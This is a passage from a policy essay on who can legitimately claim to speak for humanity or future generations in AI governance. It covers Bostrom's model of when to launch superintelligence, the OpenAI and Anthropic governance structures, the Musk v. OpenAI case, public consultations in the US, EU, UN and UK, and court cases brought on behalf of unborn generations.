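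Suppose a woman expects to live another 40 years, and that superintelligence would give her 1,000 years if it went well and kill everyone immediately if it didn't. If the probability of disaster is *p*, launching it gives her an expected 1,000 × (1 − *p*) years. That is more than 40 as long as *p* is below 96 per cent, so if she cares only about expected years, she should accept any risk below that level.

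Bostrom uses 1,400 years, roughly the average lifespan if people always had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which puts the limit at 97.1 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to her 40, the limit would fall to 33.3 per cent. Most of her tolerance for risk therefore comes from the assumption that superintelligence would stop ageing.

She may also be able to wait while researchers make the launch safer. Suppose ten years of work would cut the risk from 20 to 5 per cent, and she has a 10 per cent chance of dying in the meantime. Launching now gives her 800 expected years. Waiting gives her 0.9 × 0.95 × 1,000, or 855, plus most of the decade. Her 85-year-old father has a 70 per cent chance of dying during the wait, so waiting would give him only about 290 expected years, and he should want the launch now.

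Bostrom's main model makes this comparison for every possible launch date. It assumes that each year a fixed share of people die and safety research reduces the remaining risk by a fixed proportion. Under these assumptions, people should wait until another year of research would no longer make up for that year's deaths. The table gives some results from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* for research that removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Each column after the second adds an assumption to those in the column before it.

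| Risk if launched now | Counting all years of life equally | Discounting later years by 3% a year | Life afterwards is also twice as good | People are also averse to risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No wait | No wait | No wait | No wait |
| 20% | 8.1 months | 2.6 years | No wait | 1.1 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years | 11.1 years | 12.5 years |

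Discounting favours waiting because it shrinks the value of centuries that people would gain far in the future. Risk aversion matters because ten extra years mean more to someone with 30 years left than to someone with 1,390. Few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining life or kill them today. If the woman valued a lifespan by the square root of its length, the highest risk she should accept would fall from 96 to 80 per cent.

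Launching is still dangerous even after the longer waits. When all years count equally, people who start with a risk of 20, 50 or 80 per cent should launch once that risk has fallen to about 19 per cent.

Someone who speaks for unborn people could accept all these safety estimates and still reach a very different answer, because a year's delay matters to her mainly through the chance that another disaster destroys humanity first. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), as Bostrom summarises it, puts the best time to launch at the point when safety is improving only as fast as that background danger accumulates. If the background risk of extinction is 0.1 per cent a year, and the risk from AI starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, she should wait about 29 years, until the AI risk is just under 1 per cent, whereas Bostrom's living people would wait eight months.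 Binder was surprised how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and he warned that selfish people should be willing to risk more.

The eight-month wait also depends on a simplification. To give people an average of 40 more years, Bostrom assumes that 2.5 per cent of them die each year. But 170,000 deaths a day come to about 62 million a year, or 0.76 per cent of the world's population. Using that rate in his formula lengthens the wait to about 11 years. The correct wait would be somewhat shorter, since people alive now would die at a higher rate as they aged. Even so, an official who wants to help only living people could reasonably favour a much longer delay than the one in the table.

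Bostrom's advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly towards AGI and then perhaps pausing for months or a few years before releasing it fully, rather than launching as fast as possible. He expects safety research to progress fastest once researchers can test a system that is nearly ready to use. He lists ways a badly designed pause could do harm, such as driving the work into military programmes or turning into a permanent ban. He also says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

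*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) examines a similar choice from an AI laboratory's point of view. A month of extra research makes later development safer, but the laboratory's existing systems remain dangerous during that month. The laboratory may also have more computing power when it resumes development, so it may not restart from the same point.

### What the patient wants

In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit objected that Bostrom's surgery analogy leaves out the patient's wishes and lets a planner decide when to operate. A surgeon normally needs the patient's consent, however good the odds are. Living people may want things other than more healthy years for themselves, such as for their children to be happy, for the world to continue, or to live in a society they understand.

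Bostrom replied that he sees this way of counting as only one part of a more complex ethical view, a part that philosophers can examine separately before combining it with others. He also argued that voters and governments give little weight to people who may live thousands of years from now. One critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to human extinction as long as everyone alive is content. If most living people want humanity to continue, an advocate for the living has to include that wish.

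In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom also accuses Bostrom of ignoring people's real preferences. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1 per cent risk of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000. He objects most to the fact that Bostrom "says not a word about consent". Requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, so Haggstrom suggests that developers should first have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

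Haggstrom's condition would require asking people whether they accept the launch, rather than claiming it is good for them. The condition would be hard to apply because developers may never reach one clear moment of launch, and it could still let a majority impose a deadly risk on everyone else. But the surgery analogy makes some such condition difficult to avoid, since a man who chooses a dangerous heart operation risks his own life, while a company that launches superintelligence also risks the lives of people who refused.

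Some people also argue for faster AI on behalf of others. Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and should generally want superintelligence sooner, so a policy that gives priority to the worst off should move faster. This is a claim about their interests, and he acknowledges in a note that their wishes may differ. For example, an old woman may prefer to wait because she loves her grandchild.

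Other commenters disputed the list of outcomes. They argued that a few powerful people might use an obedient superintelligence to dominate everyone else, who could then be worse off than if they had died. They also argued that conventional research might lengthen lives without superintelligence. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would justify a longer wait, but noted that it had been slow so far.

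Some supporters of faster AI think the interests of future generations should not decide the matter. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI should be judged with the ordinary tools governments use for other policies, rather than under a special framework because of its possible link to extinction. Those tools would still require an estimate of how many living people AI might kill.

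### Humanity in a company's charter

Some AI companies have made humanity the beneficiary of their legal structure. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit, and its mission is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". Its 2018 charter says that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". Some of the lawyers Bliss interviewed hesitated to claim such a duty to future generations.

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation. It received about a quarter of the shares in the business and the power to appoint and remove the business's directors. The foundation's directors choose their own successors. Defence lawyers in a later court case valued the foundation's stake at roughly $200 billion, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. A stake that large could fund a great deal of good, but it also gives the foundation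 a strong financial reason to want the business to succeed.

OpenAI's history suggests who can penalise such a board. In November 2023 the non-profit's directors dismissed Altman. Nearly all of the company's employees threatened to leave, investors pressed for his return, and he was back within five days. Most of the directors who had removed him then left the board. Whether or not the dismissal was right, employees and investors had ways to make the board reverse it that the rest of humanity lacked.

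In 2023 Anthropic described a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose purpose is the long-term benefit of humanity. Its five trustees have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic chose the first trustees, and they choose their successors. The trustees hold a special class of shares that lets them elect some of the company's directors, eventually a majority, but a sufficiently large majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

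This gives the trustees more independence than a chief executive who promises to be careful. They can choose directors who would accept lower profits for safety. But people outside the company can't appoint or dismiss the trustees, and the shareholders who could override them stand to gain from faster growth. If the trustees approved a model that most people thought too dangerous, those people would have to rely on governments or public pressure.

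Both businesses are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose. Under Delaware law, shareholders with enough shares, generally at least 2 per cent, can sue to enforce that balance, but the public named as beneficiary can't.

### Who may enforce a promise to humanity

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and provided $38 million in its first years, sued to enforce its original purpose. He accused Altman and a colleague of turning the organisation into a moneymaking business behind his back, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He claimed that OpenAI had breached a charitable trust by misusing money given for a charitable purpose, and that the defendants had unjustly enriched themselves.

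On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a nine-person jury in Oakland, California, took about two hours to find that he had sued too late. Fortune (2026) reports that the time limit was three years. The jury's finding was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed both claims.

The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Mondaq's legal analysis *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* explains that, under the verdict form, jurors had to decide first whether Musk had sued too late and, if so, skip the other questions. OpenAI's lawyers had also argued that his donations were not specific enough to create a charitable trust, and the verdict did not settle that either. Musk complained that he had lost on a "calendar technicality".

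He asked the court for an early final judgment on these claims so that he could appeal. By August the court had not granted one, and he had not filed a notice of appeal. The judge had ordered mediation, and claims about competition were still pending. Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) reported in late November that a separate case brought by Musk's companies would go to trial in Texas on 15 March 2027. That case also concerns competition, so it is unlikely to settle what OpenAI owes humanity.

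Musk had given OpenAI money, so he had a reason to scrutinise it that most people lacked. He also owned a rival that could gain if OpenAI lost. Such mixed motives help explain why the law doesn't simply let anyone who cares about a charity enforce its purpose. If all 8.2 billion beneficiaries could sue, one might demand that OpenAI stop training models while another demanded that it release them sooner.

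American states usually give this job to their attorney general. The attorneys general of California and Delaware examined OpenAI's restructuring and decided not to oppose it after the company accepted conditions. One was that the directors of the business must consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits, on matters of safety and security. The officials negotiated this without having to prove in court that OpenAI had already broken a promise.

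Both attorneys general are elected, so voters can remove them, which makes them more accountable guardians of OpenAI's mission than Musk. But those voters live in two states with about 40 million residents, or half of 1 per cent of humanity. A farmer in Kenya is supposed to benefit from the mission as much as a Californian, but she can't vote for the officials who enforce it. California's attorney general may also hesitate to drive away a large employer.

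### Company leaders who ask for a slower pace

In September 2026 Anthropic's head, Amodei, argued for restraint in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its competitors. Altman agreed with the general aim and promised to match that commitment. Staff also called for a slower pace in a letter, "Pacing the Frontier".

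Earlier in the year, Haggstrom had criticised Amodei as a supporter of acceleration. Amodei had ended his previous essay, "The Adolescence of Technology", by saying he was confident that humanity could prevail and adding, "We have no time to lose." In both essays, Amodei appealed to the good of humanity.

People tend to believe a statement more when it harms the speaker. A car manufacturer who says his brakes are faulty will lose sales, so he probably has good evidence. Similarly, a company head who says AI development is moving too fast may frighten customers and invite regulation. Employees who own shares could lose money if their company slows down, and those who speak out may damage their careers.

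A call for everyone to slow down can also serve the caller's interests. A company that is ahead may keep its lead if its rivals have to stop, and one that is behind may gain time to catch up. Strict rules can cost a large company less, relative to its income, than they cost a small one. A reputation for caution may also attract customers and staff. An official should ask what the speaker would give up even if no other company slowed down. Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators is better evidence of sincerity than its support for coordination, because the promise didn't depend on competitors agreeing. It will be stronger evidence if the evaluators can publish findings that delay a profitable model.

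Employees' warnings deserve the same scrutiny. An engineer who has seen a safety test fail can give evidence that outsiders lack, and her willingness to risk her job is a reason to take it seriously. If she has only a general feeling that progress is too fast, she may be sincere but wrong. Her knowledge and sacrifice entitle her to be heard, but they don't authorize her to speak for humanity.

An official comparing submissions from a campaigner, an investor and a company head could first cross out every sentence that says the writer is acting for humanity. In what remains, the three might disagree about how quickly research reduces the risk, how many patients would die because of a delay, or whether a pause would move the work to another country, and she can ask for evidence on each point. Where they disagree because one counts unborn people and another doesn't, she can require them to say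 so and show how it changes their recommendations. If a submission has nothing left, it gives her no reason to prefer one policy to another.

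## How AI consultations receive these claims

AI safety groups usually don't claim to speak for humanity when they write to governments. Instead, they describe their expertise and appeal to interests that officials already have. They make the claim more often in their campaigns. Four processes give a fair idea of how officials receive it: an American request for comments, the drafting of a European code, a United Nations meeting and lobbying in the UK Parliament.

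### The American request for comments

In February 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public what its AI Action Plan should contain. The Federal Register's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) allowed any person or institution to send one response of up to 15 pages. Each response had to include the filer's name and a statement allowing the government to publish and reuse it, but filers did not have to show that they had expertise or members, or that they were exposed to harm.

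The notice didn't mention future generations, although it promised "a brighter future for all Americans". It listed risks and regulation among the possible topics, so a commenter could raise human extinction. But it said the plan's purpose was to sustain American dominance in AI and spare companies burdensome rules.

Individuals concerned about AI safety could take part as easily as organisations. An online post, *Request for Information for a new US AI Action Plan (OSTP RFI)* (2025), explained the formatting rules to readers who might want to submit a response. Davis (2025), writing as a private individual, asked the government to provide good funding for its AI Safety Institute and require developers to report their largest training runs.

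The government published 10,068 responses after removing duplicates and irrelevant ones, according to NITRD's official page, *Comments Received in Response to*. The think tank IFP found in *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025) that 9,313 came from individuals. About 40 per cent of these were anonymous or used an obvious pseudonym, despite the rule on names. Some 95 per cent concerned AI and copyright, and over 90 per cent were very short and made no substantive proposal.

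IFP concentrated on 721 submissions from organisations and used AI to extract 4,784 recommendations from them. Of these, 605 were about gathering evidence of AI's risks. A sentence claiming to speak for humanity isn't a recommendation, so readers of such a database would probably never see it.

When the White House (2025) published the comments, it cited their "huge volume" as a sign of Americans' deep interest in AI. Copyright drew the most comments, but *AI in every home*, an analysis published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, points out that the plan released on 23 July 2025 gave no guidance on it. The plan also left out a federal privacy law and firm limits on high-risk uses, both of which many organisations had wanted. It took up common requests for AI education, a stronger electricity grid and cooperation between government and industry. It also gave high priority to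 fighting "woke AI", which only a few organisations had mentioned.

Proposals had a better chance if they suited aims the administration already had. The officials therefore neither simply counted comments nor judged every argument on its merits.

Commenters also had little right to an answer. The Center for AI and Digital Policy's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) told them that the agency could disagree but owed them a reasoned response. American agencies must answer significant comments when they make binding rules, but the Action Plan was only advisory, and the notice promised only that comments would be considered. In April, a further notice in the Federal Register (2025) said that officials would consider the same responses again when they updated the national plan for AI research, so commenters could influence a second document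 without receiving a reply about the first.

In the autumn the same office asked which existing rules hindered AI, and some groups objected to the question itself. EPIC (2025), a privacy organisation, called on the office to withdraw the request and look at how AI was harming people. Anyone could respond, but people who wanted stronger rules first had to reject the question.

### What safety groups put in their filings

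The Future of Life Institute wrote its filing for a Republican White House. Van Beek (2025), in *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan*, calls the institute one of the country's "oldest and most influential think tanks" on advanced AI and mentions his 20 years as an adviser to the Republican senator John Thune. He asks for a moratorium on systems that could escape human control, partly because they could take power from the presidency. He also wants mandatory off-switches, export controls and a record of jobs lost to AI in each state.

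Van Beek writes that about three-quarters of Americans identify with a traditional religion, but that religious views are largely absent from strategic discussions of AI. He proposes a council of representatives from different faiths to advise the government. He doesn't claim to represent humanity or unborn people, and the institute doesn't claim to speak for the people who would sit on the council.

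The Future of Life Institute's *Recommendations for the AI Action Plan*, submitted to the White House, discussed protecting the presidency. The newsletter issue that announced the filing also promoted "Keep the Future Human", an essay about humanity's future by the institute's executive director. The institute had good reason to adapt its argument to its reader, and the moratorium it asked for was still a drastic measure. But an official who read only the filing would have learned little about the wider concerns behind it.

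ControlAI's *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025) makes the largest claim about humanity, warning that artificial general intelligence would threaten American security and "the survival of the entire human race". It proposes a regulator that would license the training of any model using more than 10^25 computing operations and ban systems that surpass human intelligence in general tasks. The response makes a claim about what would be good for humanity, but it doesn't say that humanity has asked ControlAI to make these proposals. ControlAI introduces itself by its policy work and news appearances.

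In the filing, ControlAI also predicts such AI may be only two to four years away. It bases this on outside assessments, public statements by company leaders, and private conversations with current and former employees of AI companies. Officials could check the public statements, but they would have to take ControlAI's word for the conversations.

Other safety groups stayed closer to the White House's terms. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *CAIS AF Submits Recommendations in Response to Administration’s AI Action Plan RFI* summarises a filing focused on keeping AI chips from dangerous actors, deterring rivals from destabilising projects and making the United States more competitive. The Center for AI Policy's *Response to OSTP RFI* (2025) first strongly agrees with the White House about American leadership, then warns that today's AI is insecure and unreliable. Americans for Responsible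 Innovation (2025) writes of transforming "American lives for the better".

Research groups relied more on their expertise. METR's *Response to OSTP on AI Action Plan* (2025) starts with trends in what AI systems can do on their own, including AI research, and warns that such systems may hide unintended goals. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025) describes the institute as a nonpartisan research organisation. The Legal Priorities Project, whose lawyers Bliss observed, is now the Institute for Law & AI and likewise offers governments legal analysis.

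AI 2030's filing, *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), says that the initiative wants AI to benefit humanity and that it has over 2,000 members in 18 countries. An official could ask for evidence of that membership, which would be about one in every four million people alive.

Safety groups got some of what they asked for in the Action Plan, though it contained no moratorium. The Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund had both proposed technology to show where advanced chips are, and the plan told officials to explore it. Other organisations had recommended the same thing, and the administration already wanted to keep chips from China, so the two groups can't take much credit.

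The filings were not typical of civil society as a whole. *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025), a study of the submissions, found that civil society groups stressed trust, accountability and reducing risk. Companies mostly favoured American leadership and light regulation, though they disagreed among themselves.

Campaigners use bolder language with the public. The *PauseAI US* profile on Idealist, a website for volunteers and job-seekers, describes the group's supporters as "all belonging to the 70% of Americans who want to Pause AI" and adds, "We make the voice of the people heard". None of the safety groups' filings described above contains a similar claim. The White House had asked for policy proposals, and a claim to be the people's voice would have taken up some of the 15 pages without making any proposal more convincing.

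### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, and a code of practice explains how they can meet them. In the summer of 2024, the EU's AI Office invited companies, civil society organisations, copyright holders, academics and other experts to apply to help draft the code, and nearly 1,000 took part. Applicants had to state their interest or expertise and say which of these categories they belonged to, but there was no category for future generations.

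Participants commented on three drafts, but 13 chairs and vice-chairs wrote the text. The AI Office chose them mainly for their expertise and independence. One chair was Yoshua Bengio, who has often warned that AI could cause human extinction. He could therefore raise that concern during drafting as a computer scientist, without a mandate from anyone.

The final code, published in July 2025, requires companies that sign its safety chapter to assess four dangers in their most advanced models: loss of control, help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. AI safety groups had more reason to be pleased with this list than groups concerned with discrimination. Early drafts had required companies to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination, but a later one made this optional.

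Two organisations that monitor lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained in April 2025 that the process favoured AI companies. Model providers had attended separate workshops with the chairs, while most other participants had far fewer chances to speak. Many civil society groups took part, but companies could explain their objections much better in these workshops than charities could by typing questions into a crowded online meeting.

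### The United Nations dialogue

The UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025 and scheduled its first annual meeting for Geneva in July 2026. All governments may take part, along with companies, researchers and civil society. Participants from outside government don't need to show that they represent anyone, but governments run the meeting. The two co-chairs, who are diplomats, summarise the discussion, and governments don't have to act on the summary.

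The rules of the UN's Global Dialogue don't give anyone the job of speaking for future generations. UN members adopted a Declaration on Future Generations and a Global Digital Compact, which covers AI, on the same day in 2024. Yusuf, Mueller-Kaler and Lozano-Jaramillo write in *Governing AI for the Future of Humanity* that nobody has yet tried to reconcile the two texts. They propose a network of experts to study possible futures for AI and advise international bodies.

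The General Assembly also created a scientific panel with only 40 seats. Its members serve as individuals and are selected for their expertise and for a balance of regions and sexes. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. These rules help prevent rich countries from filling the panel, but claiming to speak for humanity does not improve a candidate's chances.

Safety groups can still influence diplomats between meetings. The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a think tank in Geneva, offers diplomats research and training on AI. A small country's mission may have one person covering AI along with trade and health, who may welcome the help whether or not the institute represents anybody. At the UN in September 2025, the US representative rejected international efforts to govern AI centrally.

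### Lobbying the UK Parliament

Members of Parliament answer to voters, so campaigners gain more with them by showing public support. ControlAI spent many months briefing MPs and members of the House of Lords, and persuaded over a hundred of them, from several parties, to support binding rules for the most powerful AI systems. Its campaign statement describes superintelligent AI as a threat to national and global security.

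The two Houses together have roughly 1,450 members, and about 7 per cent of them publicly supported ControlAI. This is an impressive result for a small organisation, but MPs and peers have different kinds of authority. An MP's constituents can vote her out if they dislike what she signed, while members of the Lords have no constituents, though some know a great deal about defence or technology. Neither kind of authority passes to ControlAI. If an MP later decides that the rules are a bad idea, ControlAI can't hold her to her signature in the name of her voters.

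PauseAI UK's review *One year of PauseAI UK* reports that 63 British politicians signed the group's open letter, and that its largest protest a year earlier had drawn fewer than 50 people. Petitions on the UK Parliament site have a more formal effect, since the government responds to those with 10,000 signatures and MPs consider debating those with 100,000. A petition about superintelligence had 63 signatures at an early count.

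Parliament's committees gather evidence both openly and selectively. The Joint Committee on Human Rights invited written evidence for its inquiry into AI, then chose which witnesses to question in person. At one session it heard from two professors: Ethan Mollick, who studies how people use AI at work, and Roman Yampolskiy, who has long argued that nobody could control a superintelligent machine. Yampolskiy, who worries about extinction, was given one of the few witness seats because of his research.

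In September 2026 the committee called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. The government's AI update, published a week earlier, listed no bill on the most advanced systems. Ministers have also rejected a pause. PauseAI's *UK Technology Secretary overlooks risks posed by AI* quotes the minister, Liz Kendall, as saying that a pause would leave other nations to exploit the technology "to their advantage and our disadvantage". PauseAI replied that it wants an international agreement and has not asked Britain to stop alone. Kendall's argument would be strong against a British pause, but she would need a different objection to a treaty, such as the difficulty of checking that other countries comply.

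| Setting | Who could take part | What they had to show | Future people in the rules? | What became of the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US AI Action Plan, 2025 | Anyone, with one response each | A name and permission to publish | No | Officials published 10,068 responses; the plan took up some common requests and ignored others |
| EU code of practice, 2024–2025 | Applicants from listed categories | Relevant interest or expertise | No | Thirteen chairs and vice-chairs revised three drafts; loss of control became a risk companies must assess |
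| UN Global Dialogue, 2026 | Governments and other stakeholders | No mandate from the public | No one appointed to speak for them | Co-chairs summarise the discussion; governments need not act on it |
| UK Parliament | Anyone may write to members; committees choose witnesses | Nothing to write; expertise or experience to be a witness; signatures for petitions | No | Over a hundred members backed ControlAI's campaign; the government has not proposed the law it wants |

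### Who was missing from the summits

The argument about who gets to take part became prominent at the AI Safety Summit, which the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The government invited only about a hundred people and organisations. More than a hundred civil society organisations and individuals, including the Trades Union Congress, wrote to the prime minister calling the summit a "missed opportunity". They complained that it focused on remote dangers and marginalised the workers and communities that AI was already affecting.

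Britain had invited the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety, along with some prominent critics of AI companies, such as the AI Now Institute, so the guests held differing views of the danger. But researchers filled most of the places for civil society. The unions had a good case, because an expert who can describe how hiring software rejects people can't negotiate on their behalf, as a union can for its members.

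Later summits had other priorities. The Seoul summit in May 2024 is best known for voluntary safety promises from 16 AI companies. France broadened the agenda of the February 2025 Paris summit to include jobs, culture and the environment, and more than 10,000 people contributed to a consultation beforehand. This time people worried about catastrophic risks felt ignored. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the Paris summit a "missed opportunity" too.

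Valentine Jones reports in *Warning… ‘governments are racing ahead’ with AI* that about 20 people joined a PauseAI protest in London's Parliament Square that week. The organiser, Joseph Miller, complained that governments were racing ahead "with no consent from society". He was right that nobody had asked most people, but a protest of about 20 couldn't show that society would refuse.

Organisers can open a summit to many more people without giving any more of them influence over its results. India opened much of the New Delhi summit of February 2026 to the public, and very large crowds came. Members of the public could visit the exhibition and listen to speeches, which they could not do at Bletchley, but they had no part in drafting the declaration that governments endorsed.

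### Seats, counts and public backing

A false claim to represent humanity does little damage in an open consultation, but it can keep someone else out of a meeting with limited seats. A minister who has eight seats and gives one to "the voice of humanity" may have none left for a nurses' union. Her choice is harder to defend if that group has expertise but no members, since another expert could have provided the same information.

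Outsiders often can't check whom officials include in AI consultations. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compares consultations in Australia, Colombia and the United States. The Australian government reported holding three ministerial roundtables with 64 participants. It published most of the written submissions it received, but Aaronson and Moreno couldn't find out who had attended the live events. If someone at one of those roundtables claimed to speak for future generations, outsiders had no chance to dispute it.

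The comparison also shows that the number of submissions means little. Australia received 510, about one for every 52,000 inhabitants. A 2024 American consultation on AI models that anyone can download drew 326, or one for every million inhabitants. Colombia received 73. Individuals sent 74 per cent of the American comments and 36 per cent of the Australian ones that were public, while academics sent more than half of the Colombian ones. Aaronson and Moreno attribute the low turnout partly to weak publicity, and warn that such calls mostly attract insiders who already know how to influence policy. A campaign group with a mailing list could easily have become the largest source of submissions in any of the three countries.

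Even a rule that rewards numbers may require very few signatures. A petition by PauseAI Australia collected 168 signatures in 30 days, and the responsible minister still gave an official reply. The reply was courteous, and it was useful because the group learned the government's position. An advocate who later cited it as evidence of public concern would overstate its significance.

Politicians who already agree with a campaign may want evidence of public support before they act. *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, an appeal for funding, describes a member of the European Parliament who shared PauseAI's concerns but felt unable to do much without public pressure. PauseAI offers to build a movement that can apply that pressure. Politicians' need for public backing gives the group a good reason to recruit members, but also a reason to overstate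 how united they are.

In the discussion of *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, someone who helps run a PauseAI group estimates that about half of the people who join care much less about extinction than about other problems with AI. The group still tries to focus on extinction when it addresses politicians. If it told a politician that 1,000 local people had joined, about 500 of them might be mainly worried about data centres, jobs or something else. This is only one organiser's estimate, but an official could ask any group for a survey of its members.

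### What an official could ask

When a group claims to speak for humanity, an official can start by asking whom it means. PauseAI US is fairly clear about this in its public profile, which mentions "all types of Americans" and the 70 per cent who want a pause, so its claim covers neither people in Kenya nor unborn people. A group that says "future generations" should say whether it means people who will exist whatever happens or people who will exist only if humanity survives.

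The official can then ask for evidence. She could ask PauseAI US for the wording and date of the poll behind the 70 per cent figure, and whether respondents could choose to continue development instead, as they could in Politico's poll. She might also ask how many members the group has and whether they voted on the proposal in front of her. If the group says it acts for unborn people, she can ask which of their interests the proposal protects and how.

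The official can often learn more by asking about dissent, because campaigners rarely volunteer that information. She could ask what share of members opposed the proposal, whether any organisation declined to sign it, and who else claims to speak for the same people but wants the opposite policy. A campaigner for a pause might name a patients' group that wants faster research. A campaigner who insists that nobody could sincerely disagree probably hasn't looked very hard for people who do.

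The Future of Life Institute recommended a $200,000 grant to PauseAI US, according to its *PauseAI US* (2026). An official who receives letters from both organizations should know about the grant.

She should also ask whether the group wants exactly what it proposes. On a fundraising page, PauseAI US says that most of its benefit will probably come from moving the Overton window, the range of policies people consider acceptable, so that more moderate safety measures become possible. It also says it considers a pause the best solution, so the demand is sincere. Still, an official who knows this can ask which lesser measures the group would support, and whether the people it cites as backers of a pause would support them too.

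Anyone should be able to comment without answering these questions. Groups should answer them if they want a reserved seat or want officials to treat their submission as the view of many people, and so should companies that claim to act for humanity. If officials publish the answers beside the submissions, members who never agreed to a group's proposal and patients it claims to speak for can read them and object.

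## Courts and public offices that act for future people

AI consultations don't provide for anyone to speak for future generations, but judges in environmental cases have had to decide who may do so. A ministry can read every comment it receives, but a court's judgment may bind people who took no part in the case, so courts limit who has standing to bring one. A few countries have also paid someone to look after the interests of future generations.

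### Children suing for their descendants

In 1990 a group of Filipino children, through their parents, sued the Philippines' environment secretary, Fulgencio Factoran. They wanted him to cancel all existing timber licences and claimed to "represent their generation as well as generations yet unborn", according to the Supreme Court's decision in *Oposa vs. Factoran*. A trial judge dismissed the case, but the Supreme Court revived it in 1993.

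University College Cork's *Case Law Database* reproduces the passage that made the ruling famous, in which the judges had "no difficulty" in letting the children sue for themselves, others of their generation and later generations. They reasoned that every generation has a responsibility to leave the next a healthy environment. The judges thought the children were also carrying out this duty by defending their own right to such an environment, as ESCR-Net's *Oposa et al. v. Fulgencio S. Factoran, Jr. et al* explains, so the children needed no permission from their descendants.

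An AI safety group could borrow only part of this reasoning. The judges tied the children's standing to the Philippine constitution's right to "a balanced and healthful ecology". A lawsuit over AI would probably have to rely on a more general right, such as the right to life.

The ruling also changed less than its fame suggests. The legal scholar Dante Gatmaytan has argued that the judges didn't need to mention unborn people, because the children were alive and could have sued for themselves. The Supreme Court sent the case back for trial, and Gatmaytan found that the ruling had done little for the forests.

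Justice Marvic Leonen, who joined the same court later, wanted it to stop allowing suits on behalf of unborn generations, or to allow them only in rare cases. In a 2014 case about an American navy ship that had run aground on a Philippine reef, he warned that people who sue for unborn generations may bind them to a result they had no chance to argue about, including a defeat caused by a bad lawyer. Leonen would allow such a suit only if it had a clear legal basis, concerned an existing right and was necessary to prevent an imminent catastrophe. He would also require that nobody it represented, born or unborn, could have an opposing interest. A group that sued to stop the training of a dangerous AI model would struggle to meet the last condition, because the developer could point to future patients who might want medicines the model could help discover.

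### A danger the court could not remedy

To sue in an American federal court, a plaintiff has to show a concrete injury that the defendant caused and ask for a remedy that the court has the power to order. Twenty-one young people sued the US government over climate change in 2015. The climate scientist James Hansen joined them as guardian for future generations. They wanted the court to make the government draw up a plan to phase out fossil fuel emissions.

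In *Juliana v. United States* (2020), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled two to one against the young people who had sued the government over climate change. The majority accepted that climate change was injuring at least some of them and that government policy had contributed to it. But it held that designing and supervising a national energy policy was work for elected politicians, not judges. Because the case failed for that reason, the court didn't have to decide whether the climate scientist James Hansen could represent future generations. Judge Josephine Staton dissented. She compared the government to one that shuts down its only defences while an asteroid heads for Earth, and thought a court could usefully slow the damage even if it couldn't stop it.

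The young plaintiffs pursued their case until March 2025, when the US Supreme Court declined to hear it. The Justice Department (2025) complained that their lawyers had "tied up the United States in litigation" for nearly a decade.

An American group that asked a judge to order the government to prevent superintelligence would face the same difficulty, however good its evidence of danger. It would do better to ask for something a judge could order in a few words, such as that an agency enforce a testing rule Congress had already passed.

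Young plaintiffs have done better in American state cases. Justia's *U.S. Supreme Court Denies Appeal in Climate Change Lawsuit* mentions a Montana ruling in favour of a right to a safe and livable climate, and a settlement in which Hawaii promised to decarbonise its transport system by 2045. Montana's constitution expressly protects the environment "for present and future generations", and the plaintiffs there challenged particular state laws, which a court can strike down.

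In 2021 Germany's Constitutional Court partly upheld complaints from young people about a climate law that left most of the hard cuts in emissions until after 2030. It reasoned that such drastic cuts would then restrict the complainants' own freedom, so it could protect the future without giving unborn people legal standing. The same reasoning could apply to some AI cases, since a child can object now to a law that might leave her with little control over her government in old age.

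### When an association may sue for others

The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024) gives the most detailed guidance on who may represent people threatened by a danger that affects everyone. An association of older Swiss women, and four women who also applied as individuals, complained that Switzerland was doing too little about climate change, which makes heatwaves more frequent and more deadly for older people.

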